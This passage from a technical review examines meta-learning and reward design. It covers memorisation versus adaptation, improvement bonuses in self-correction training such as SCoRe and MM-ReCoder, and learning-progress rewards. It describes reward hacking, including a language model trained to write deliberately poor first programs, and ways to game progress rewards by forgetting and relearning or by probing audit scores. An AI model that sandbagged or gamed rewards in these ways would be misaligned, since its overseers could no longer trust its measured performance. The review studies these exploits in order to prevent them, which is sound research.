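Researchers who evolve neural networks met a related problem before MAML existed. *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search* (Risi, Hughes and Stanley, 2010) calls learning to learn "highly deceptive", because following the score leads the search away from the goal. Early on, a fixed rule of thumb can raise the score more easily than the ability to learn can, so evolution tends to settle on the fixed rule.

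In a hypothetical T-shaped maze, food is placed in one arm at random for each agent and stays there for ten runs. An agent that always turns left finds food in 5 runs on average, while one that remembers where the food was finds it in 9.5. An intermediate stage between these two is an agent whose connections change after each run in ways unrelated to the food. It averages 5 runs with food at best, and fewer if the changes disrupt its steering. Selection by score therefore tends to remove partly developed learning mechanisms. Norman and Clune's agents faced a similar obstacle, because exploring lowered their score until they could use what they found.

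Risi and colleagues' solution, novelty search, ignores the score and keeps any agent that behaves in a new way. It found intermediate behaviours that score-based search missed. *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn* (Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues, 2009) reports an earlier experiment in which novelty search significantly outperformed score-based search in a T-shaped maze whose deceptiveness the researchers could adjust.

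Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can instead lose an ability to generalise that they had earlier in training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studied transformers that adapt to examples in their input without changing their parameters. In one setting, the model is given the colours of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. A generalising model bases its prediction on how many balls of each colour have been drawn. A memorising model uses the draws to infer which of its training urns they probably came from. If those urns hold 60% and 90% red balls, its predicted probability of red never falls below 60%, however many blue balls come out of a new urn.

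The models memorised when there were few training urns and generalised when there were many. With an intermediate number, they generalised first and switched to memorising as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between error and complexity. Memorising nearly always gives lower error on the training tasks, but it is more complex because the model has to store each task. In the T-maze, the fixed habit is the simple solution, which may be why the order is reversed there.

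In a similar experiment with random sequences, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*) found two thresholds for the number of training tasks. Below the lower threshold, a small transformer memorised the tasks. Between the two, it generalised for a while and then memorised, and above the upper one it kept generalising. They suggest that above the upper threshold the network can no longer store and retrieve the separate tasks. If so, adding tasks works much as Yin and colleagues' penalty does, by making memorising harder. However, *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) found that more varied tasks improved performance on unseen tasks for two kinds of learner but made one of them less accurate on its training tasks.

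### Gaming or ordinary overfitting?

Yin and colleagues treat memorization as a form of overfitting. They think the designers chose the right objective, high performance after adaptation across all tasks, but estimated it from too few tasks. If the rotation problem included enough objects, no network could store every reference position, and memorization would stop working. More data usually doesn't stop specification gaming, however. After a million more races, the boat that circled to collect powerups could still have scored just as well by circling.

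Memorising could be called gaming because the outer loop uses only the score on the training tasks, and memorising earns a good score while defeating the score's purpose. In the rotation problem, memorising even scored better than adapting, which is the reversal that Skalse and colleagues call hackable. But ordinary overfitting also raises a training score at the expense of the true goal, so their definition doesn't distinguish gaming from overfitting.

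A better guide is whether more training tasks would remove the behaviour. They would in the rotation problem, so overfitting is the better name there. The usual check for overfitting would miss it, though, because a memorising network can do well on new pictures of its training objects and fail only on new objects. If a fixed function solved every task the designers could draw, more tasks would not help. Ignoring the data would then do no harm on those tasks, and would count as gaming only if the designers had also wanted the learner to be able to adapt to other tasks.

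Negative adaptation is closer to gaming, because it happens on tasks that training covered and the objective does not penalize it. Whether the designers would reject it depends on the use. Deleu and Bengio worry about robots, where a worse policy could cause physical damage. For a simulated runner, the higher average may be all the designers wanted.

### Testing whether adaptation contributed anything

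The simplest test is to measure performance before adaptation. *Online Task Adaptation via Self-Organisation* (2026) tests an image classifier with an empty memory and reports scores between 17.9% and 21.9% on every task. Chance is 20%, so any accuracy above that came from adaptation. But a low starting score doesn't guarantee that the learner will adapt well to new tasks. On MiniImagenet with five examples per class, Yin and colleagues' unpenalised MAML also scored near chance before adaptation, at 21.0%. It reached 41.6% on new classes, compared with 53.8% for the version with the penalty.

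If a system updates itself continuously, researchers can switch the updates off. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (*METTA*, 2026) did this with a simulated agent whose memory updates at every step, but kept the summaries it carries between episodes. Success hardly changed on a set of robot-arm tasks where the agent could see its goal, but fell sharply in a maze where it had to search for the goal. On a pushing task with a hidden goal, the agent without updates started far behind and had not caught up after 25 episodes. This fits Yin and colleagues' account, since an agent that can see its goal has less to learn from experience.

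A change in performance could also come from disturbing the parameters in any direction. *GOALPOST* (2026) controls for this in a model that plans how to push blocks and adapts during testing. After extra training, the frozen model succeeded on 43.3% of tasks, and adaptation added 15.5 or 18.4 percentage points, depending on the learning rate. Adding a specific shift to the frozen model instead of adapting it beat adding a random shift by 12.4 and 21.0 points. The random shift changed success by at most 1.4 points, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the gain.

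Shuffling the adaptation data tests Yin and colleagues' definition directly. The tester gives the learner another task's data, or the right examples with the wrong labels. If the score stays the same, the learner wasn't using the data. If the score drops a lot, the learner was using the data, but perhaps only to identify a task it had already stored, like the transformer with its urns. Only testing on new tasks shows whether that is all it does, as the table shows for tasks that the learner can't identify from the input alone.

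| Learner | Before adaptation | With another task's data | On new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | Same as after | No change | Poor |
| Uses the data to pick a stored task | Low | Large drop | Poor |
| Learns the task from the data | Low | Large drop | Good |

The new tasks have to differ from the training tasks in the way that matters. After training on opening doors, Atamuradov's robot arm could close them 42% of the time but could never pull a lever. During training, its success rate on new tasks levelled off and then fell slightly while its success rate on training tasks kept rising, which a test only at the end would not have shown.

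A learner can also score worse when it is given more examples of a task. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026), a network trained with 15 examples per task answered 88% of new questions correctly when it had 25 examples, and 41% when it had 40. The extra examples carried more information about the task, but performance depended on how closely the test resembled training. Another network, an LSTM trained with 14 examples, stayed between 80% and 83% from 14 examples to 40.

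## Does a reward for improvement make it pay to start badly?

It does if the bonus for improving is large enough and training gives the first attempt credit for what happens in the second. Suppose a language model answers the same question twice. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the designers add a bonus of α times the improvement to the two scores, r1 and r2:

r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1) = (1 − α)r1 + (1 + α)r2

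The right-hand side is the same sum rearranged. When α is greater than 1, the weight on r1 is negative, so a correct first answer lowers the total.

| First answer, second answer | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Right, right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −1 | −9 |

Sabotaging the first answer may also hurt the second, because a model that revises its work usually builds on what it wrote before. If sabotage lowers first-answer accuracy by x and second-answer accuracy by y, it still raises the total reward whenever y/x is below (α − 1)/(α + 1). At α = 2, sabotage raises the reward if the second answer loses less than a third as much accuracy as the first. At α = 10, the limit is about 82%.

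Changing the bonus formula doesn't avoid the problem if the bonus still depends only on the two scores. If fixing a mistake earns more reward than being right twice, a model that could have been right twice gains by making a mistake and then fixing it. Whether the model learns to do this depends on which parts of its output are reinforced during training.

### Why SCoRe needed a bonus

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used this bonus with α = 10 in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SCoRe, trains a model to answer a question, look for mistakes and answer again, with no hint about whether the first answer was right.

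The researchers worried that models didn't correct themselves at all. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% right at first and 41.4% after revising. Revision changed 4.6% of the answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong. After fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers, the model scored 52.4% at first and 54.2% after revising. When the researchers added pairs in which both answers were right, it scored 55.0% both times, and revision didn't change whether any answer was right.

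Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the second answer had a similar result. Both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't grow. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model can score equally well on the training problems by correcting its first answer or by getting it right and repeating it. They compare this with the memorization problem that Yin and colleagues described, in which a learner solves its training tasks without using the adaptation data. The model may have learned to repeat its answers because, before training, its revisions made over three times as many answers wrong as they fixed. It could therefore gain 11.2 points on the second answer just by leaving the first unchanged.

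SCoRe has two training stages. Stage I rewards the second answer and penalises any change in the first:

maximise E[r2 − β × D_KL(first answers now ‖ first answers of the original model)]

D_KL measures how far the model's distribution of first answers has moved from the original. The penalty discourages the model from making its first answers either better or worse, so it must earn reward mainly by revising. Stage II rewards both answers and adds the bonus. On MATH, it also lowers the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.01, so it protects the first answer mostly through how it assigns credit.

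In the conference version of the paper, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) spell out that rule. Training reinforces the words of the first answer according to r1 alone, and the words of the second according to r2 + α(r2 − r1). More generally, if later rewards count towards the first answer with a discount factor γ, its return is

r1 + γ[r2 + α(r2 − r1)] = (1 − γα)r1 + γ(1 + α)r2

SCoRe sets γ to 0, which leaves only r1. With γ = 1 and α = 10, the weight on r1 would be −9. The researchers tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, and the model went back to repeating its answers. The weight on r1 was still positive (0.2), so this test doesn't show what a larger bonus would have done.

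The credit rule also changes the bonus's effect. By the time the model writes its second answer, r1 is fixed, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, just as subtracting the starting accuracy did in *Learning to Self-Evolve*. On average, the second answer therefore counts 11 times as much as it would without the bonus.

### Did SCoRe's first answers get worse?

Kumar and colleagues did not report any deliberate underperformance. SCoRe's summed formula creates an incentive to underperform, but the credit rule keeps that incentive from directly affecting the first answer. The table gives accuracy on MATH for the full method and for versions with one part changed.

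| Version | First answer | Second answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Training on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No fresh first answers in training | 60.4% | 60.6% | +0.2 |

First-answer accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus, which is the best evidence on whether the bonus encourages bad first answers. Training on single answers gave a slightly better first answer, so learning to correct may have slightly lowered first-answer accuracy. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, SCoRe raised second-answer accuracy from 56.7% to 64.6%, while first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems.

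SCoRe's improvement on MATH also came mostly from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The change in accuracy from the first answer to the second rose by 15.6 points, with 14.4 points coming from this reduction and 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers.

First answers did get worse in one of the additional tests, which used a small open model, Gemma 2 2B. On Functional MATH, a variant of MATH, first-answer accuracy fell from 21.4% to 17.5% early in Stage I, despite the penalty for changing first answers. Stage II brought accuracy up to 23.4%. The drop came before the bonus applied, so the bonus can't explain it.

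The credit rule may not remove every advantage of starting badly. Kumar and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest training reward. If that reward included the bonus, this selection would favour versions with weaker first answers, even though no gradient did.

### A model that learned to start badly

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, observed the behaviour itself. They trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart from a picture. The model sees the chart its first program draws, or the error message if the program fails, and then writes a second program. In one set of experiments, the reward was

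R2 + γR1 + η × (1 if R2 > R1, otherwise 0)

where R1 and R2 score the two attempts from 0 to 1 and γ is now the weight on the first attempt. The table shows the results on a chart benchmark scored out of 100.

| Training reward | First attempt | Second attempt | Charts improved | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt only (γ = 0, η = 0) | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| With improvement bonus (γ = 0, η = 0.1) | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
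| With bonus and first-attempt reward (γ = 0.5, η = 0.1) | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |

The bonus made the model's first attempts much worse. The share of first programs that ran at all fell from 91.8% to 64.5%. The second attempts were only 0.4 points better than without the bonus, so nearly all the apparent improvement came from the lower start. Tang and colleagues call the poor first attempts intentional. Their figures show that training reinforced these attempts, which could happen without the model planning them.

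SCoRe's α was 10, whereas a bonus of 0.1 was enough here. The main difference is that Tang and colleagues gave each pair of attempts a single score and used it to reinforce both, so a poor first program got credit for the bonus that followed. Their training algorithm also divides each reward by the spread of rewards within a group of eight pairs. When the final charts in a group score about the same, even a small bonus can account for most of the difference in reward.

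Starting badly does not harm someone who sees only the final chart. It still counts as specification gaming, because the researchers wanted a model that refines its work and treated the poor starts as an exploit.

Shared credit can reinforce bad starts even without a bonus. *Learning to Correct (2026)* points out that when a model succeeds only on its second try, a score for the whole run also reinforces the words of the wrong first answer. This makes the signal that the first answer was wrong less clear, though it doesn't give a wrong start more reward than a right one.

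Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) report in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* that they have seen the same exploit in their own training code, but they give no figures. Their model answers a question, argues against its own answer, judges that argument and answers again. The reward for a right final answer doubles if both the first answer and the objection were wrong, which could encourage the model to answer wrongly at first.

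They also give 1 point for a right first answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling. A model that is right throughout scores 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4. One that starts wrong, receives a wrong objection and still reaches the right answer scores 2 + 0.4 = 2.4, so starting wrong can at best match starting right. First-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for the model Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B.

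Abbasloo and Cheng also trained both models with SCoRe. On Qwen3-8B, SCoRe produced slightly better first answers than training for accuracy alone (55.3% vs. 54.1%). On Gemma-2 9B, its first answers were worse (32.9% vs. 37.0%), and about 5% of first answers during training were in an unusable format, compared with under 2% for the other methods. The Gemma results might reflect a weak form of the exploit. But Stage I held the first answers close to the original model's for half of a short training run, which could also explain the gap.

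Other designs create an incentive to start badly, though no one has reported a model doing so. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) reward a model for correcting a wrong answer, but give no such bonus when the model is right at once and stops. An earlier training stage rewards the first answer separately. The revision stage drops that reward, but its gradient still affects how the model writes the first answer. For one model, average final accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 43.9% to 48.0% between the stages, but that figure doesn't show whether its first answers got better or worse.

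### Beating one's own average

A learner can also compete with its own past. Nath, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *SIBRE*, replace the reward at the end of an episode with G_t − ρ_t, where G_t is the episode's total return under the original rewards and ρ_t is a running average of earlier returns. After each episode the average moves part of the way towards the latest result:

ρ_{t+1} = ρ_t + β(G_t − ρ_t)

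An agent that does badly for a while lowers its average and can then collect rewards for recovering, but it first gets negative rewards for doing badly. Suppose β is 0.1 and the agent has been earning 10 per episode for so long that its average is also 10, so its reward is 0 each time. If it deliberately earns nothing in one episode, its reward is −10 and its average drops to 9. When it goes back to earning 10, its rewards are 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. These rewards approach a total of 10 but never exceed it, so the agent can't profit from the bad episode.

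The moving average makes early performance matter less, because earning a point also raises the standard for later episodes. A point earned with k episodes still to come adds (1 − β)^k to the total over many episodes, or about 0.12 when β = 0.1 and k = 20. An agent that planned across episodes would have little reason to make an effort early on, but it would not gain by failing. SIBRE's learning algorithm treats the average as fixed during each episode, so it doesn't optimize for even this weaker incentive.

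Nath and colleagues prove that an algorithm that would find the best policy under the original rewards still finds it under SIBRE. The proof assumes that the agent trains long enough between updates of the average to beat any average below the best achievable return. In their experiments, they updated the average after every episode and still found faster and more stable learning on several games and navigation tasks.

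The protection against deliberate failure depends on penalizing the agent for the whole drop in performance. If the reward could not go below zero, the agent would lose nothing by failing an episode on purpose and would still earn almost 10 for the recovery. Nath and colleagues also describe an earlier scheme for packing boxes, which gives +1 if an episode beats the 75th percentile of recent results and −1 if it doesn't. Under that rule, a disastrous episode is penalized no more than a mediocre one. Ten small improvements could also earn more than one large one, so an agent that planned ahead might spread its progress over many episodes.

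### What each remedy gives up

One remedy is to measure the baseline on a frozen copy of the model. The bonus becomes α(r2 − b), where b is the copy's score on the same question, and the total is r1 + (1 + α)r2 − αb. The learner can't change b, so a right first answer always adds a point. However, a model can now earn the full bonus by getting better at first answers and then repeating them, which is the collapse that SCoRe's bonus was meant to prevent. Once the learner is much better than the copy, it also gets credit for improvement on most questions whether or not it corrects anything.

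Rewarding the first attempt separately has a similar drawback. The weight on r1 must be at least α to cancel the incentive in the two-answer formula, and then correcting a mistake no longer earns more than being right twice. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, a weight of 0.5 on the first attempt stopped the sabotage, but the model then repeated its code in over half the cases. The formula still allowed a milder exploit, though the model didn't learn it. Scoring 0.85 twice earns 1.275, while scoring 0.84 and then 0.85 earns 1.37, because any improvement brings the whole bonus.

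Tang and colleagues had more success with a baseline that the learner couldn't influence during the comparison. The model wrote one first program per chart and then eight revisions of it. Training compared the revisions with one another and reinforced only those, so a worse start gave none of them an advantage. After this stage, the model improved 14.4% of charts and made 8.4% worse. Its first attempts scored 79.8, lower than the 81.8 from training both attempts together, because nothing rewarded them directly. A further stage trained both attempts on the final score alone, with no improvement bonus. This raised the score to 83.7 for first attempts and 86.0 for revisions, the best final result in the comparison.

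Two other methods give a failed first answer no credit for a later success. *Reflect, Retry, Reward (2025)* has a model write a reflection after a failed attempt and try again. If the second attempt succeeds, training reinforces only the reflection. *ScRPO (2025)* collects the model's wrong answers and has it analyse and correct them. The reward depends on whether the corrected answer is right, but training reinforces only the analysis.

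A further risk of using old or borrowed mistakes is that a model may learn to fix them without learning to fix its own. Kumar and colleagues tested this with faulty programs written by another model. A model fine-tuned on pairs of wrong and right answers repaired 59.8% of the programs, nearly as many as the 60.6% repaired by a model trained with SCoRe. When the models revised their own programs, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell by 1.8 points between attempts, while the SCoRe model's rose by 12.2.

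Keeping the first answer fixed and rewarding only the second can also leave a weak model with little to learn from, if its second attempts almost never succeed. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models (2025)* reports that training with SCoRe's first stage collapsed on small models, and suggests that they were too poor at correcting themselves to begin with.

More generally, cutting the link between the first attempt and later rewards prevents a model from learning to deliberately make attempts that fail in informative ways, such as a program whose error message shows what to fix. The original MAML had the same limitation, and E-MAML removed it by crediting first attempts for later rewards, so that learners would explore. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of credit reinforced the spoiled first programs.

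## Can a reward for learning progress be earned by forgetting and relearning?

A learner rewarded for learning progress earns reward every time its error falls. If it loses nothing when its error rises, it can earn the same reward repeatedly by forgetting something and relearning it.

Suppose the robot chef's error is the number of utensils it would look for in the wrong place, and this number swings between 1 and 3. A signed reward subtracts 2 when the robot forgets and adds 2 when it relearns, so each cycle earns zero. A clipped reward counts any negative amount as zero, so each cycle earns 2.

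| Step | Error | Signed reward | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | – | – |
| Forgets | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Relearns | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total after one cycle | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total after 100 cycles | 1 | 0 | 200 |

Neural networks can repeatedly forget and relearn a task. In *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained an agent on a small grid with obstacles until it succeeded 80% of the time, then on an empty grid until its success rate on the first task fell to 10% or less. The agent forgot and relearned the first task every time they repeated this. In some runs, forgetting took longer each round, but in others the cycle stayed regular. The researchers decided when to switch tasks, but a learner that chose its own training tasks could produce the same cycle.

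Forgetting can also raise the progress signal in a working system. *CURIOUS* (2018) describes an agent that uses measured learning progress to choose which skill to practise. When the agent forgot a skill it had mastered, its measured progress on that skill went up, and it started practising the skill again. This is useful when the signal only directs practice, but an agent also trained to maximise the signal could raise it by forgetting.

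### Why reward progress instead of error?

Learning-progress rewards were introduced to fix a problem with an earlier reward for curiosity. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) recalls that his first curious agents, in 1990, earned reward in proportion to their prediction errors. This was meant to send them where they had most to learn, but it works only if a large error means that the learner can improve. An agent rewarded for error will seek out anything it can never predict, so in 1991 he switched to rewarding improvement.

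Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes the thought experiment, in which a television showing static attracts an agent rewarded for prediction errors, as a repeated coin flip would. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by adding a television and a channel-changing action to a maze, and confirmed that randomness can be a problem for such agents. The source of the errors doesn't have to be truly random. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the example of a robot that keeps running into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce.

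Schmidhuber's general version of the reward is compression progress. The agent stores everything it has observed and looks for shorter ways to encode it, and its reward is the number of bits it saves. A dark room gives no reward because the agent can already compress what it sees almost completely, and static gives none because the agent can't compress it at all. A new regularity, such as a single law for how different objects fall, saves bits until the agent has fully learned it.

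*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward on a 30-by-30 grid. Half the cells always showed the same pattern, and the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for error had an average error of 7.11 on the learnable cells, about what a model would get by guessing mid-gray for every pixel. An agent rewarded for its latest improvement reached 2.94, worse than the 2.35 of an agent that moved at random, which Bhaskara and Wang attribute to the noise in measuring improvement from a single observation. Their own method, which subtracts a learned estimate of the error that will remain after training, reached 1.86.

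Other results are more favourable to progress rewards. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) compared the average error they expected from a model's previous version with the error of its current version. In a simulated car task, they added an action that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. This cut their agent's coverage of the environment from 76.5% to 67.0%, a relative drop of 12%. Six other methods lost between 33% and 86% of their coverage, although four of them had explored more than this agent without the noise.

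### Why signed progress adds up

These experiments measure progress on whatever the agent happens to observe. Mittal and Gupta's signed reward measures it on a sealed audit instead, so it adds up to L(θ_0) − L(θ_T), the starting error minus the error after the last step, T. Over three steps, for example, the errors in between cancel:

[L(θ_0) − L(θ_1)] + [L(θ_1) − L(θ_2)] + [L(θ_2) − L(θ_3)] = L(θ_0) − L(θ_3)

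Each further step adds the previous final error and subtracts the new one, so the same holds for a run of any length.

A learner that ends with the error it started with therefore earns nothing overall, however many times it forgot and relearned. If the error can't fall below some minimum, its total reward can't exceed the starting error minus that minimum.

The same argument limits the reward a learner can get from a noisy television. Suppose part of the audit asks for predictions of a fair coin, and the learner starts out 90% sure of heads. Its average log-loss, a standard penalty for misplaced confidence, is about 1.74 bits per toss. No model can average below 1 bit, so the learner earns 0.74 bits for learning that the coin is fair and can earn no more after that.

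If negative rewards are clipped to zero, the penalty for forgetting no longer cancels the reward for relearning, and a learner can benefit without forgetting anything important. If its error alternately rises and falls by 0.01 for 10,000 steps, the clipped reward adds up to 50 with no net improvement.

Designers who want to avoid negative rewards could instead give a reward only when the error reaches a new low. Relearning would then earn nothing, because it would only bring the error back to its earlier low. However, a learner that forgot everything at the end would keep all its earlier rewards, whereas the signed total would subtract that loss.

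### Auditing with a limited number of examples

Real audits use a panel of n test examples, so the measured error L̂(θ) differs somewhat from the true error L(θ). Let Δ be the largest such difference for any parameters the learner could reach. The measured rewards add up to L̂(θ_0) − L̂(θ_T). The panel can overstate the starting error by at most Δ and understate the final error by at most Δ, so

total measured reward ≤ L(θ_0) − L(θ_T) + 2Δ

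If Δ is 0.1, a learner can earn at most 0.2 more than its true improvement. This limit is the same after ten steps or ten million, because the intermediate measurements and their errors cancel, leaving only the first and last measurements.

For N models that the researchers fix before drawing the panel, with errors between 0 and R, a standard result gives

Δ ≤ R √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. With R = 4.6, a thousand models, 512 examples and a 5% chance of failure, Δ is at most 0.47. Quadrupling the panel halves this figure. In Mittal and Gupta's tests, Δ shrank in proportion to n^−0.527, close to the n^−0.5 in the formula.

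It is hard to know which parameters the learner could reach. A large network that can memorise the panel may have a tiny measured error but a large true error. Δ is then large, so the bound still holds but guarantees very little.

### What happens when a condition fails

Mittal and Gupta broke the conditions one at a time, mostly using computer-generated grid puzzles and 20 runs per test. To test clipping, they cycled a model between states and added up its signed and clipped rewards separately. The signed total averaged −0.07, so the model ended slightly worse than it began. The clipped total averaged 1.42 and was higher than the signed total in every run. Because the researchers imposed the cycle, the test shows how much reward it would earn, but not that a learner would discover it.

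Scoring progress on the data the learner was training on produced a much larger discrepancy. This measure overstated progress about 40-fold, giving totals of 29 to 30 when progress on the sealed audit was only 0.72 to 0.74. Biasing the training data further made audit progress slightly negative.

A learner can earn reward by forgetting and relearning even when the reward is signed, meaning that it turns negative when error rises. Suppose that learning task A makes the learner forget task B, and the reverse. If the reward measures error on each task only while the learner trains on that task, the learner earns reward each time it switches and relearns. It isn't penalized for forgetting, because error on the other task rises while it isn't being measured.

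Oudeyer and colleagues describe how a robot could earn progress rewards without learning anything. Some early systems compared a robot's current average error with its average error a little earlier, even if it had changed activities in between. The robot could then earn a reward by switching from an activity that was hard to predict to an easy one. If its error was 5 while gripping objects and 1 while watching a still wall, switching would look like a gain of 4. Later systems compare errors only between similar situations.

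Schmidhuber's formula avoids this problem by comparing the old and new compressors on the same data, the agent's whole history. Forgetting something in that history would also lower the reward. But the agent still influences its history, so it can add data that will be easy to compress later.

Looks's *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* reports a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk that exploits this weakness. An agent has a program generate 2n random-looking bits from a hidden seed of n bits. At first, the agent has to store all 2n bits. Once it reads the seed, it can store just the seed and the short program, saving about n bits. It can make the reward as large as it likes by choosing a larger n. Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a similar scheme, in which devices encrypt a simple pattern and later reveal the key.

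Looks points out that the trick fails if the reward ignores computing time and the agent can find any compression program, because the agent could then test every possible seed and reading the real one would save nothing. But practical agents can't do that much computing. Looks suggests giving more weight to data people care about, such as books and faces. A sealed audit blocks the trick more directly, because it excludes data the agent makes for itself.

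An audit requires the designers to decide in advance what is worth learning. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, want self-improving systems to generate their own tasks without human filtering or hand-made curricula. Such a system could make a real discovery and earn nothing for it because the audit didn't cover the subject. They also note that progress can be measured only after the system has used the computing time, so they study how to predict it from past progress. In their mathematical model, more computing time never makes the shortest known description longer, so forgetting can't occur. A real network's past progress might be a less reliable predictor, since some of it could come from relearning.

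### Memorising the audit, or guessing it from scores

A learner can also do well on a panel by memorising it. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a panel of 24 examples, it appeared to improve by 2.39, but on fresh examples it got worse by 1.50.

Hiding the examples isn't always enough either. In another test, an attacker saw only the audit scores and used them to choose its next changes to a model. After 8,000 queries to a panel of 200 examples, the measured improvement was 3.24 higher than the improvement on fresh examples. Mittal and Gupta had set 2Δ at 1.64 for this test, and the gap exceeded it in all 20 runs.

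This is consistent with the theorem. With R = 4.6 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for Δ gives the same 1.64 for 8,000 models fixed in advance. The attacker chose each model after seeing the earlier scores, so it could pick models that this calculation didn't cover.

The researchers then tried four defences against the same attack:

| How the audit releases scores | Overstatement |
|---|---|
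| Exact score on the same panel every time | 3.24 |
| Score on a fresh subsample | 1.37 |
| New score only for a clear improvement on the best so far | 0.00 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 |
| One score only | 0.00 |

All four defences kept the overstatement below 1.64, although it was still large with fresh subsampling. Bigger panels also helped. Without any defence, the attack crossed the threshold in every run with panels of up to 800 examples and in no run with panels of 3,200 or more. On full-size puzzles, where the panel was large compared with the number of queries, the attack stayed below the threshold.

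The defences work by giving the learner less information, which also makes the reward less useful for training. If scores are rounded, for instance, small real improvements might earn nothing until they add up to enough to change the rounded score.

### Does an honest reward make a better learner?

A reward that is hard to game can still be a poor guide to what to study. To test this, Mittal and Gupta used 24 kinds of puzzle that a model could learn and 8 kinds that were pure noise. They used the same algorithm to choose the training puzzles but changed the reward each time. They also tested sampling all the puzzles equally and an "oracle" that was given the list of learnable ones.

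| Way of choosing puzzles | Final accuracy | Share of training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Signed progress on the audit | 38.7% | 21.9% |
| Prediction error | 33.8% | 50.4% |
| Random network distillation | 37.1% | 25.1% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 34.7% | 17.9% |
| Equal sampling | 37.6% | 25.0% |
| Oracle | 39.1% | 0% |

Random network distillation rewards an agent for inputs on which it can't yet predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network. These tend to be unfamiliar inputs. The audit reward led to higher accuracy than this method in 17 of 20 runs, and it beat both kinds of prediction error in all 20.

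The audit reward's accuracy lead over equal sampling was only 1.1 percentage points. Mittal and Gupta call this gain narrow and give more weight to the reduction in training on noise. Much less training went to noise with the audit reward than with prediction error, but only about 3 points less than with equal sampling. Prediction error in learned features led to less training on noise than either the audit reward or equal sampling, and still had lower accuracy. Even the oracle beat equal sampling by only 1.5 points, so choosing better puzzles couldn't help much in this experiment. The audit reward's main advantage here is that it is harder to game.

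### What the signed total leaves out

The theorem takes the starting error as given. A learner that can raise this error before measurement begins can start at 3, end at 1 and earn 2, even if it could have started at 1. Spoiling a first answer to make the second look better works the same way. If the designers take a new starting measurement each day, a robot that forgets overnight and relearns in the morning would earn 2 every day under a signed reward. To prevent this, the designers have to use the last measured error as the next day's starting error.

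The learner must also be unable to alter the audit, and the audit must measure what the designers care about. An audit of the robot's estimates of where the utensils are doesn't measure how many plates it broke while learning their locations. Mittal and Gupta say that their guarantee doesn't certify that the audit covers everything a deployer cares about, or that the agent is safe.

Even within an audit, progress may not be the kind a user wants. In one experiment, rescaling a model's confidence in its answers changed its log-loss but not its accuracy. A learner could therefore earn a reward by becoming less overconfident without getting any more answers right. Better-calibrated confidence is real progress for a weather forecaster, but it makes no difference to someone who sees only the final answers.

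Discounting causes a different problem, because the errors cancel fully only if every step has the same weight. Suppose γ = 0.9, and a learner reduces its error by 2 now but loses the whole gain ten steps later. Its discounted reward is

2 − 2 × 0.9^10 ≈ 1.30

The learner has gained nothing overall. With a discount factor of 0.9, a lasting improvement of 2 ten steps from now would be worth only 2 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.70, so the discounted reward favours quick but temporary learning over slower, lasting improvement.

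Discounting still doesn't make it worthwhile to forget something just to relearn it. The penalty for forgetting comes first and so counts for more. Forgetting now and relearning ten steps later is worth −1.30. Over an unlimited run, the discounted total works out as

L(θ_0) − (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥1} γ^{t−1} L(θ_t)

This is the starting error minus a weighted average of all later errors, with more weight on the early ones. The learner does best by reducing its error early and keeping it low.

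Designers who care only about the final model can give every step equal weight. Schmidhuber's 2008 objective does this over the agent's lifetime, although he describes his 1991 system as maximising a discounted sum. Bhaskara and Wang derive their reward in the limit where the discount factor γ approaches 1, because they want an accurate model at the end of training and don't mind if the rewards come late.

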